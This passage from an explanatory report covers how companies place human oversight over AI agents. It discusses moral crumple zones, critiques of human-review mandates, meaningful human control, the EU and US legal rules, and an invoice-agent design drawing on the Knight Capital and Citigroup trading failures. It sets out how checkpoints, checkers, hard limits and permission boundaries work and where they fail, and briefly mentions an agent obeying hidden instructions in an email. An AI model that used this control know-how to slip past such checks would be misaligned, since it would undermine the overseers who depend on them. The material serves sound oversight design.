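3. Whoever could have refused a payment should answer for it.

It follows that somebody answers for every payment, but the second premise is weak because a person who can press "reject" may not be able to tell which payments deserve it. The clerk could have rejected the $8,000 payment only by also rejecting thousands of others that looked the same. Reviewers who face many requests also often approve by reflex. The company could question the clerk, but the clerk may be the wrong person to question.

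#### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names the problem of a person with limited control over an automated system taking the blame when it fails. The person protects the system by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators thought too much water was flowing and shut off pumps that were helping to cool the reactor. Newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators had to estimate it using misleading readings from a tank. Managers had also kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

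Elish's account of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people, is more useful for designing checkpoints. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they failed to recover from a stall. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so only the pilot can have failed if the handover then goes wrong.

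A company could put its clerks in the same position by describing its agents as "accurate, subject to human review". It would then count every wrong payment as a review error and never as an agent's error.

The Air France crash fits Elish's definition less well than Three Mile Island does. Elish accepts that the pilots had enough information to react, so some of the blame may have been fair. But Elish objects that news reports focused on the pilots and put other causes far down the page, such as the sensors that Airbus had already begun replacing on other aircraft.

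The 2018 Uber crash shows how different parties can be responsible in different senses. Uber had disabled the car's built-in safety features, which might have stopped the car before it hit the pedestrian. The safety driver, who may have been looking at her phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, which settled with the victim's family.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. By the time the public heard about them, months of investigation had traced the fault to the software, and the manufacturer took the blame. Elish suggests that moral crumple zones tend to form soon after a highly publicised accident. If so, good records could protect a clerk by giving investigators better evidence than his name.

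Elish writes about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability. A handful of well-known accidents is too few to tell how often operators take more than their share of the blame, but the accidents show that a company can have a named operator and still learn little from blaming them.

#### Green's critique of oversight policies

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) reviewed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for people to oversee algorithms, and compared them with research on whether people can do this reliably. Most of the evidence suggests they can't. Police in London, for example, judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate.

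Green argues that requiring human oversight does harm because it makes flawed systems look safe and shifts blame from agency leaders and suppliers to frontline staff. In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed its human operators, though the chief and the companies had put the poorly tested system into use.

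Courts can make the same mistake. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer-generated risk score when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green observes that a score can improve decisions only by changing some of them, so it has no purpose if it may only support decisions a judge would have reached anyway.

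Green would replace human oversight with "institutional oversight" as the main safeguard. Before adopting an algorithm, a public agency would have to justify it in writing, give evidence that any planned human review works, and obtain public approval. The invoice company has no public to consult, but it could apply the rule about evidence and count its clerks' review as a safeguard only after showing that they catch forged delivery notes.

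One of Green's recommendations goes too far for agents. He says officials should improve or stop using an algorithm if they don't trust it without a significant number of human overrides. That makes sense for a system that makes the same kind of prediction about everyone, but an agent can be good at routine invoices and bad at disputes, and the company can send the disputes to a manager. Green also cites an exception to his general finding, in which staff using a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors.

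#### Incentives and appeals

There are still good reasons to name a person who answers for an agent's actions. Rahwan argues that a person who will bear the consequences of a mistake has an incentive to avoid it, and nobody has yet found a way to punish an algorithm. A supplier with a complaint can also appeal to the named person.

The incentive helps only if taking more care would change the result. A clerk with about 30 seconds for each payment can't phone the warehouse about all of them, however worried he is about his job. He can protect himself by rejecting anything unusual, but some honest suppliers would then go unpaid. The same pressure would do more good if it fell on the manager, who could close the gap for every invoice by adding one sentence to the policy. Rahwan's argument supports this, since his accountable person can be a programmer in a slow loop as well as an operator in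 a fast one.

Whoever hears an appeal needs the time and authority to reverse the decision. A clerk who rejected an invoice is a poor choice to hear the supplier's complaint, so a company with approval checkpoints still has to appoint someone else. A company with a human-as-reference design also has to appoint someone, and the manager who handles exceptions is an obvious candidate.

Naming a culprit also solves only part of the problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci identify four responsibility gaps: in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, which is the duty to prevent harm. Disciplining the clerk would at best deal with culpability. It wouldn't explain why the agent accepted the supplier's own note or give anyone the job of preventing the next forgery.

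### Meaningful human control

A person's presence in the loop may not be enough for "meaningful human control", a phrase that the campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013 in the debate on autonomous weapons. The phrase still has no universally accepted definition (Liu and Xu, 2025, *Human-controllable AI*). *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives an influential account, based on a theory of when people are morally responsible for their own actions, with two necessary conditions called tracking and tracing.

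**Tracking** means that the system responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. If the reasons or the facts were different, its behaviour would change to match. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the idea with a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It gave good results, but only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The agent that accepted the forged delivery note had the same fault, because it responded to the note rather than to the delivery that a note usually accompanies.

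"Tracking" has a different meaning here than in the control engineering term "tracking error". *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that classic control theory emphasises the causal link between a controller and a machine, while this account concerns whether the machine's behaviour follows its controllers' reasons. The payment for the faulty parts fails the tracking condition even though it involved no tracking error.

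**Tracing** means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. This person needn't be present when the system acts. Similarly, a drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink beforehand.

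The same person has to meet both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its commanders are responsible for using it, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Each group meets only one requirement, so nobody satisfies the tracing condition. The invoice company would have the same gap if the developer knew that forged documents could easily fool its agent but expected customers to check them, while the manager accepted responsibility for payments but believed the agent could detect forgeries.

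#### Which design meets which condition

A checkpoint tracks reasons better when the clerk knows a relevant one that isn't written down, such as the complaint about the faulty parts. But tracking requires that the decision would change if the facts did, and most of Anthropic's testers approved even an obviously dangerous command. When the company has recorded the relevant reasons, a good checker will often track them better than a tired person.

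Sometimes the reasons don't settle the matter, so no supervisor can track the right answer. Kozlovski argues that the framework has neglected such cases. Suppose paying a small supplier early would save it from bankruptcy but leave the company short of cash for a week. Either choice may be reasonable, and a rule that always requires the same one hides the fact that somebody had to choose.

The human-as-reference design does better on the tracing condition. The manager can think about the policy for as long as she needs and test it on old invoices to see what it would have allowed. The clerk probably knows that others will hold him responsible, but he may not know how the agent matched the documents. Kozlovski adds that to meet the condition, a company has to give the responsible person suitable training and a practical way to act, not just designate someone arbitrarily.

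The manager's advantage disappears if she doesn't understand how the checker interprets her words. It also shrinks if she relies on the default rules of a product such as Claude Code or Codex. Part of the responsibility then falls on a developer who understands the checker but has never seen the company's invoices.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also say that operators have a duty to find out beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make this possible. On this view, the clerk should object before he agrees to approve 100 payments an hour from a summary screen. Expecting this of him is fair only if he can object without losing his job, which means much of the duty falls on his employer.

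Meeting both conditions doesn't make a system good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack has meaningful control over the weapon. A company would also have meaningful control over agents that reliably pay small suppliers late because it wants to keep the cash.

### What the law requires

Some laws require a person to make the decision, while others require only that people can oversee the system.

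| Rule | What it covers | What people have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Decisions that significantly affect an individual | Make the decision, unless an exception applies |
| California's September 2026 ban | Firing employees | Make the decision |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems | Oversee the system, with stricter rules for remote biometric identification |
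| US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous weapons | Exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" |
| Singapore's 2026 guidance | AI agents | Approve high-stakes actions and oversee the rest |

#### Where a person must decide

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. If a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A human-as-reference design can therefore be lawful under these two exceptions if it has a working appeal route.

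SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave lenders a score that predicted whether someone would repay, and an applicant with a poor score was refused a loan. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though a person formally had the final say. If only the lender's step counted as a decision, companies could avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by splitting the work between them.

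The case concerned a score that one company passed to another, but by similar reasoning an agent's recommendation might count as the decision if the employee who approves it almost always follows it. Some official guidance that Green reviewed goes further and warns that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. The agreement rate is a poor measure of whether a decision is solely automated, because careful reviewers will usually agree with an accurate system and careless ones can lower the rate by disagreeing at random.

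California's ban on leaving firing decisions to AI alone puts a person in the loop for every dismissal, however reliable the employer believes its system to be. How much this protects workers depends on what that person does. A manager who talks to the employee and looks at their work may discover that the system misread their absences. But one who just signs a list of names each Friday adds very little protection, and could become the moral crumple zone if a dismissed employee sues.

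#### Where oversight is enough

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, override it and stop the system. Companies that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the systems' logs for at least six months. High-risk uses include recruitment and assessing an individual's creditworthiness, but not ordinary invoice payments.

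These rules don't generally require a person to approve each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for some police and border uses. For other systems, supervision by exception could be enough if the overseers can intervene. They can override an irreversible action only before it happens, so some actions may need a checkpoint in practice, even though the article doesn't prescribe one.

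The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

Under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, commanders and operators can exercise judgement when they decide which weapon to use, where, for how long and against what. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must also review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field.

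Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether advance judgement of this kind is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Peter Asaro, who insists that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens, and Mark Roorda, who thinks following NATO's existing targeting procedures can be sufficient. They agree with Roorda that control doesn't have to be close in time or place. But they doubt that current procedures guarantee control, because a commander may follow every step without understanding what the weapon will do. The same doubt applies to a manager who approves a payment policy she hasn't tested.

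#### Singapore's guidance on agents

The Singapore government's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, advises companies to set an agent's limits before deploying it and to require human approval at significant points, such as before an irreversible action. It also advises them to check whether that approval is working, which comes close to Green's demand for evidence. A 2026 framework from the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, concerns control while an agent is acting. The 40 invoice agents act so fast that most of that control would have to come from a checker.

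#### Paying and refusing to pay

None of these rules requires a person to approve an ordinary payment from one company to another, but a refusal to pay may need one. If the supplier is a self-employed cleaner and the checker alone keeps blocking her invoices, the decision affects an individual, perhaps seriously enough for Article 22 to apply. The company would then need a person to make the decision, or an exception that lets it automate the refusal, even though its agents could lawfully pay her without asking anyone.

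## Choosing a placement for each kind of action

A company can choose a different design for each kind of action unless the law requires a particular one. For example, an invoice agent both reads delivery notes, which changes nothing, and sends payments, which may be impossible to recover. Using one design for the whole agent would either interrupt people whenever the agent reads a note or leave its payments unsupervised.

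### Six properties of an action

| Property | Favours a checkpoint | Favours a reference and checker |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Nobody can undo it | Someone can undo it cheaply |
| Size of loss | One mistake is serious | Each mistake costs little |
| Volume | A few a day | Hundreds an hour |
| Time available | It can wait for hours | Waiting defeats its purpose |
| Ease of judging | A person can recognise a bad one | A person would see no more than the checker does |
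| Stating the wish in advance | It depends on circumstances nobody can list | Written rules cover nearly every case |

Reversibility is partly a matter of degree. *Task-State Governance* (2026) distinguishes actions that software can undo completely, such as clearing a draft, from those that need a second action to compensate for the first, such as a cancellation message after a mistaken notice. Some actions have no remedy. Reversibility also depends on the circumstances, since a deleted file is recoverable only if someone kept a backup. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) therefore sorts an agent's tool calls into five classes according to what the agent's owner could restore or compensate for. By default, its software refers calls in the three least recoverable classes to a person. A company should class a payment by the worst recipient it could plausibly reach, because a fraudster won't return a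 double payment as an honest supplier would.

Harm to people other than the user counts toward the size of a loss. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends concentrating human attention on actions that affect these people, are uncertain, or are hard to reverse.

The number of steps an agent takes already seems to influence placement, whatever the stakes. Anthropic found that 87% of its customers' tool calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. One likely reason is that approving each step becomes impractical when there are more of them.

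People can also overestimate how well they judge an action. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults.

When the properties conflict, reversibility is a sensible place to start. A company that can easily undo an action doesn't have to get it right beforehand. If the action is irreversible, the company needs to know whether anyone has enough time and knowledge to judge it. If no one does, the company has to limit what the agent can do or change the action.

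### Contracts, file edits and hiring

Signing a contract suits a checkpoint because it is slow and irreversible. A company may sign only a few contracts a week, so a lawyer can read each one. A checker still helps by marking the clauses that differ from the company's standard terms.

It is hard to put the checkpoint early enough. In many countries an exchange of emails can create a binding contract, so an agent that negotiates by email might commit the company before anyone sees a signature page. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that asking a person after an irreversible action is "notification rather than control". The company should require approval for any message that makes or accepts an offer.

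Editing files under version control is fast and reversible, so a reference and checker suit it. Approving every edit would take more time than undoing the occasional bad one. But an edit is easy to undo only until something depends on it. Restoring an earlier version of a program won't bring back data that customers lost while using the faulty one, and a password that an agent published stays exposed after a developer deletes it. Publishing is therefore a separate action and may need a checkpoint even if editing doesn't.

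Hiring is slow, but employers find it hard to state what they want. They can list the qualifications a job requires, but usually can't say in advance how to weigh one candidate's unusual career against another's excellent references. A checker would have to apply a written substitute, such as years of experience. A human decision isn't necessarily fairer, because people are also inconsistent and biased judges of candidates. The argument for having a person decide is that they can revise the criteria when they meet a candidate they didn't anticipate.

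A human checkpoint at the end isn't enough. Suppose 400 people apply for a job and an agent shortlists five. The manager who picks one of the five makes a real choice, but the agent has already rejected 395 people. She will find out if the person she hires is bad at the job, but not how the rejected candidates would have done, so errors in the shortlisting can continue indefinitely. The employer could let the agent reject people only for failing requirements that the employer can state fully, such as having a licence to practise, and have someone read a random sample of the rejected applications.

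### Market orders and the Knight Capital loss

Placing market orders is fast and irreversible, and neither design is sufficient for it. If orders wait at a checkpoint, the price may move before the reviewer answers, and no team could read thousands of orders a second. A checker is fast enough, but if it misses a fault, people learn of the problem only after the trades have gone through. The firm also needs something that limits the damage until people can react.

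In 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because it lacked such a limit. Its order router was ordinary software rather than an AI agent, but it was just as hard to supervise at that speed. The US Securities and Exchange Commission describes what happened in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

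| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers |
| 2005 | Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg to stop once it had filled a customer's order, and didn't retest the function |
| From 27 July 2012 | Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's activation flag, but a technician missed one of the eight servers |
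| 1 August, from 8:01 a.m. | An internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opened, and the eighth server began sending orders without stopping |
| The next 45 minutes | Staff tried to fix the router while it traded, and removed the new code from the seven good servers, which then ran Power Peg too |

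While processing 212 customer orders, the router made 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it would have to buy back.

Senior staff noticed large positions building up when the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring tool didn't display it or send alerts, and nothing connected the limit to the router. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about a second. Only software could have stopped the orders at that point.

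The SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of failure in November 2010. Rule 15c3-5 (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires brokers with direct access to a market to have controls designed to reject orders that would exceed a preset total for a customer or the firm, orders of an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates.

Staff guidance in the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) requires automatic checks before a trade unless people handle the whole trade by hand, with no electronic system helping to execute it. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

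#### Limits that nobody can click through

A limit protects a firm better than a warning that people can dismiss. In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed the figure into the wrong box, creating a basket of orders worth $444 billion. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes a pop-up with 711 warnings, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning the system let traders override.

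Hard blocks, which no trader could override, stopped $248 billion of the basket. Other controls halted most of the rest, but Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake and lost $48 million. The FCA concluded that a hard block on the basket's total value, which Citigroup's New York desk had had since 2013, would have prevented the incident.

A hard limit is a permission boundary, so it still works when a person's or a model's judgement fails. But it also stops good orders on an unusually busy day, and someone then has to decide whether to raise the limit.

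A company can go further and remove an agent's permission to use any tool it doesn't need. Similarly, Knight could have deleted its Power Peg function without losing anything, because it hadn't used the function for nine years.

It should also decide in advance when to disconnect a running system, which Knight had not done. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that an emergency off switch needs predefined triggers. A limit on total losses or spending is a useful trigger because nobody has to predict what will cause the problem.

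### Changing the action itself

A company can sometimes change an action to make it easier to supervise. With staging, the agent prepares the action and a separate component carries it out. For example, an invoice agent could add payments to a list that the company releases at 4 p.m., and anyone could remove a payment before then. The agent must not have the login that releases the money, or it could skip the stage. *MMLA* (2026), a design for AI systems that adapt as they work, similarly lets the system make proposals in a sandbox while an independently governed component decides which ones take effect.

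Delayed execution gives people time to notice a mistake. Citigroup's trading algorithm was due to spread its sales over the day, which is partly why it had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion of orders it received when the trader cancelled them 14 minutes later. The delay helped because the trader happened to check a risk display. The desk responsible for monitoring the orders hadn't escalated any of the 284 alerts about their size. But delaying invoice payments can cost the company early-payment discounts.

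An action is harder to undo once it has affected the outside world. Tallam borrows database engineering's "saga pattern", in which developers pair each step with another that compensates for it. If an agent orders the wrong parts, for example, the paired step cancels the order. An action with no compensating step, such as sending an email, would need explicit authorisation in the policy.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Rolling back can also cause harm. An agent that restarts from a copy saved before it made a payment may pay again. Giving each payment a unique number lets the ledger reject the repeat.

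A spending cap limits the damage from repeated mistakes. If the 40 agents together can pay any one supplier at most $25,000 a day, a fraudulent supplier that goes unnoticed for two days costs at most $50,000, however many invoices it sends.

Batching actions into a plan reduces the number of decisions, and people seem to scrutinise plans more than single prompts. A manager who approves 200 payments together can see the total and spot duplicates. But the worst item in a batch can be easy to miss, as it was in the pop-up with 711 warnings. The batch's summary should therefore begin with the total and the unusual payments.

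### Placing the invoice agent's actions

| Action | Placement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Routine payment | Reference with escalation, plus a cap on totals | There are 1,200 an hour, and the policy can state the conditions |
| Adding a new payee | Checkpoint | There are only a few a day, and each one permits many later payments |
| Changing a supplier's bank details | Prohibited for agents | A false change redirects every later payment |
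| Changing the payment policy | Prohibited for agents | The agents would be setting their own limits |

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) would require the owner's renewed approval for every payment, deletion and permission change. That is reasonable for someone whose assistant makes two purchases a week, but the invoice company would have to hire many reviewers. "Payments" is too broad a category for that company, because paying a known supplier for a matched order is very different from paying a stranger.

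A payment to a new payee suits a checkpoint because a person can find evidence that isn't in the invoice. The manager can look up the supplier's registration and ask the colleague who supposedly placed the order. Payments above $10,000 also keep their checkpoint.

A checkpoint for changes to bank details would be too easy to pass. The agent would show the manager a new account number and a letter from the supplier, which a fraudster may have written, and she could approve the change with one click. If the agent's login can't alter the record, she has to enter the account number herself, after calling the supplier on a phone number the company already had. This restriction also holds if the agent follows hidden instructions in an email. The checker wouldn't catch a false change later, because it compares each payment with the account on file, which would now be the fraudster's.

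The agents can suggest changes to the payment policy, but a person has to make them. Rule 15c3-5 similarly requires brokers, in general, to keep exclusive control of their limits, so that customers can't adjust the limits on their own trading. A policy change affects up to 48,000 payments a week, so a second person should test the new wording on old invoices before approving it.

Agents will also attempt actions that nobody thought to list. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends applying prohibitions first, then rules that allow low-risk actions, and sending everything else to a person. This causes more interruptions at the start, but the company can write a rule for any case that keeps recurring.

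### Double costs, split payments and old limits

With a mixed design, the company has to write a policy and maintain a checker, and it still needs people at the checkpoints. *When Agents Act Unwatched* argues that less supervision of individual steps moves the work of checking instead of removing it. Someone has to define the agent's permissions beforehand and validate the results afterwards.

The extra checkpoints needn't take long, though. Suppose the company adds six payees and changes four suppliers' bank details a day, and each check takes ten minutes. That adds up to 100 minutes a day, on top of the exceptions, compared with 80 hours a day to read every payment for 30 seconds. A company with 20 invoices a week should probably have someone approve them all and do without a checker.

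The saving also depends on how well the system chooses which cases to refer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed humans to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%.

Another objection is that limits on single actions encourage splitting a large action into smaller ones that each stay under the limit, which can also happen without any intent to evade it. Citigroup had a $2 billion hard block on each order in a basket. That block and another on the number of shares stopped 58 orders, but the other 291, worth $196 billion in total, passed.

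A cap on totals closes much of this gap, and Rule 15c3-5 also covers orders that are too large "over a short period of time". But a fraudster could spread invoices across several fake suppliers, so the company should also add up payments by bank account and owner, and review a random sample of small payments.

Limits also go out of date. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a share if its price moved by more than a set percentage. Staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the error in May 2022. A 5% threshold would have stopped more of the mistaken orders. A temporary change should expire automatically unless someone renews it.

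A review also has to cover how a system could malfunction. Knight reviewed its controls, but its initial assessment mostly listed them and confirmed that they worked as intended. It didn't cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The SEC expects brokers to monitor continuously whether their credit limits are still appropriate.

### Measuring whether a checkpoint earns its cost

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring what human oversight detects and how well people intervene, not just whether an approval button exists. A test that mixes planted errors with correct cases measures both detection and false alarms.

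In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the ratings that were off by four points, but only 29% of those off by two. A company that tests its reviewers only with obvious errors will therefore overestimate how many errors they catch in general.

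Companies can build such tests from invented documents. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) used 120 sets of synthetic financial audit documents, 100 of them with exactly one known error each. An invoice company could do the same with forged delivery notes and altered account numbers.

Sampled audits find errors that nobody thought to plant, but they need large samples when errors are rare. If auditors check 300 random payments and find nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%. To show that it is below about 0.1%, they would have to check 3,000 payments without finding an error, which would take 250 hours at five minutes per payment. Sampling large payments more heavily makes better use of the auditors' time.

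The company should also count how often a review changes the outcome for the better. Suppose the manager reviews 120 requests for new payees a month, which takes 20 hours and costs $1,200. She rejects six. Two are frauds that would have cost $5,000 each, and four are from genuine suppliers, where each delay costs the company $200. The checkpoint saves $10,000 and costs $2,000, although only one review in 60 improves the outcome.

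But if the checker would have blocked both frauds anyway, the checkpoint loses $2,000 a month. The company can find out by running the checker on the same requests and recording its verdicts without acting on them. In Anthropic's test with 1,053 people, this comparison showed how little the human approvals added.

A high approval rate is harder to interpret because careless reviewers also approve nearly everything. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* suggests that repeated approval of similar actions may mean the company can safely automate them, while frequent overrides may call for more constraints. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also supports relaxing approval requirements as agents prove reliable. However, the company should relax a checkpoint only if its reviewers also catch most planted errors.
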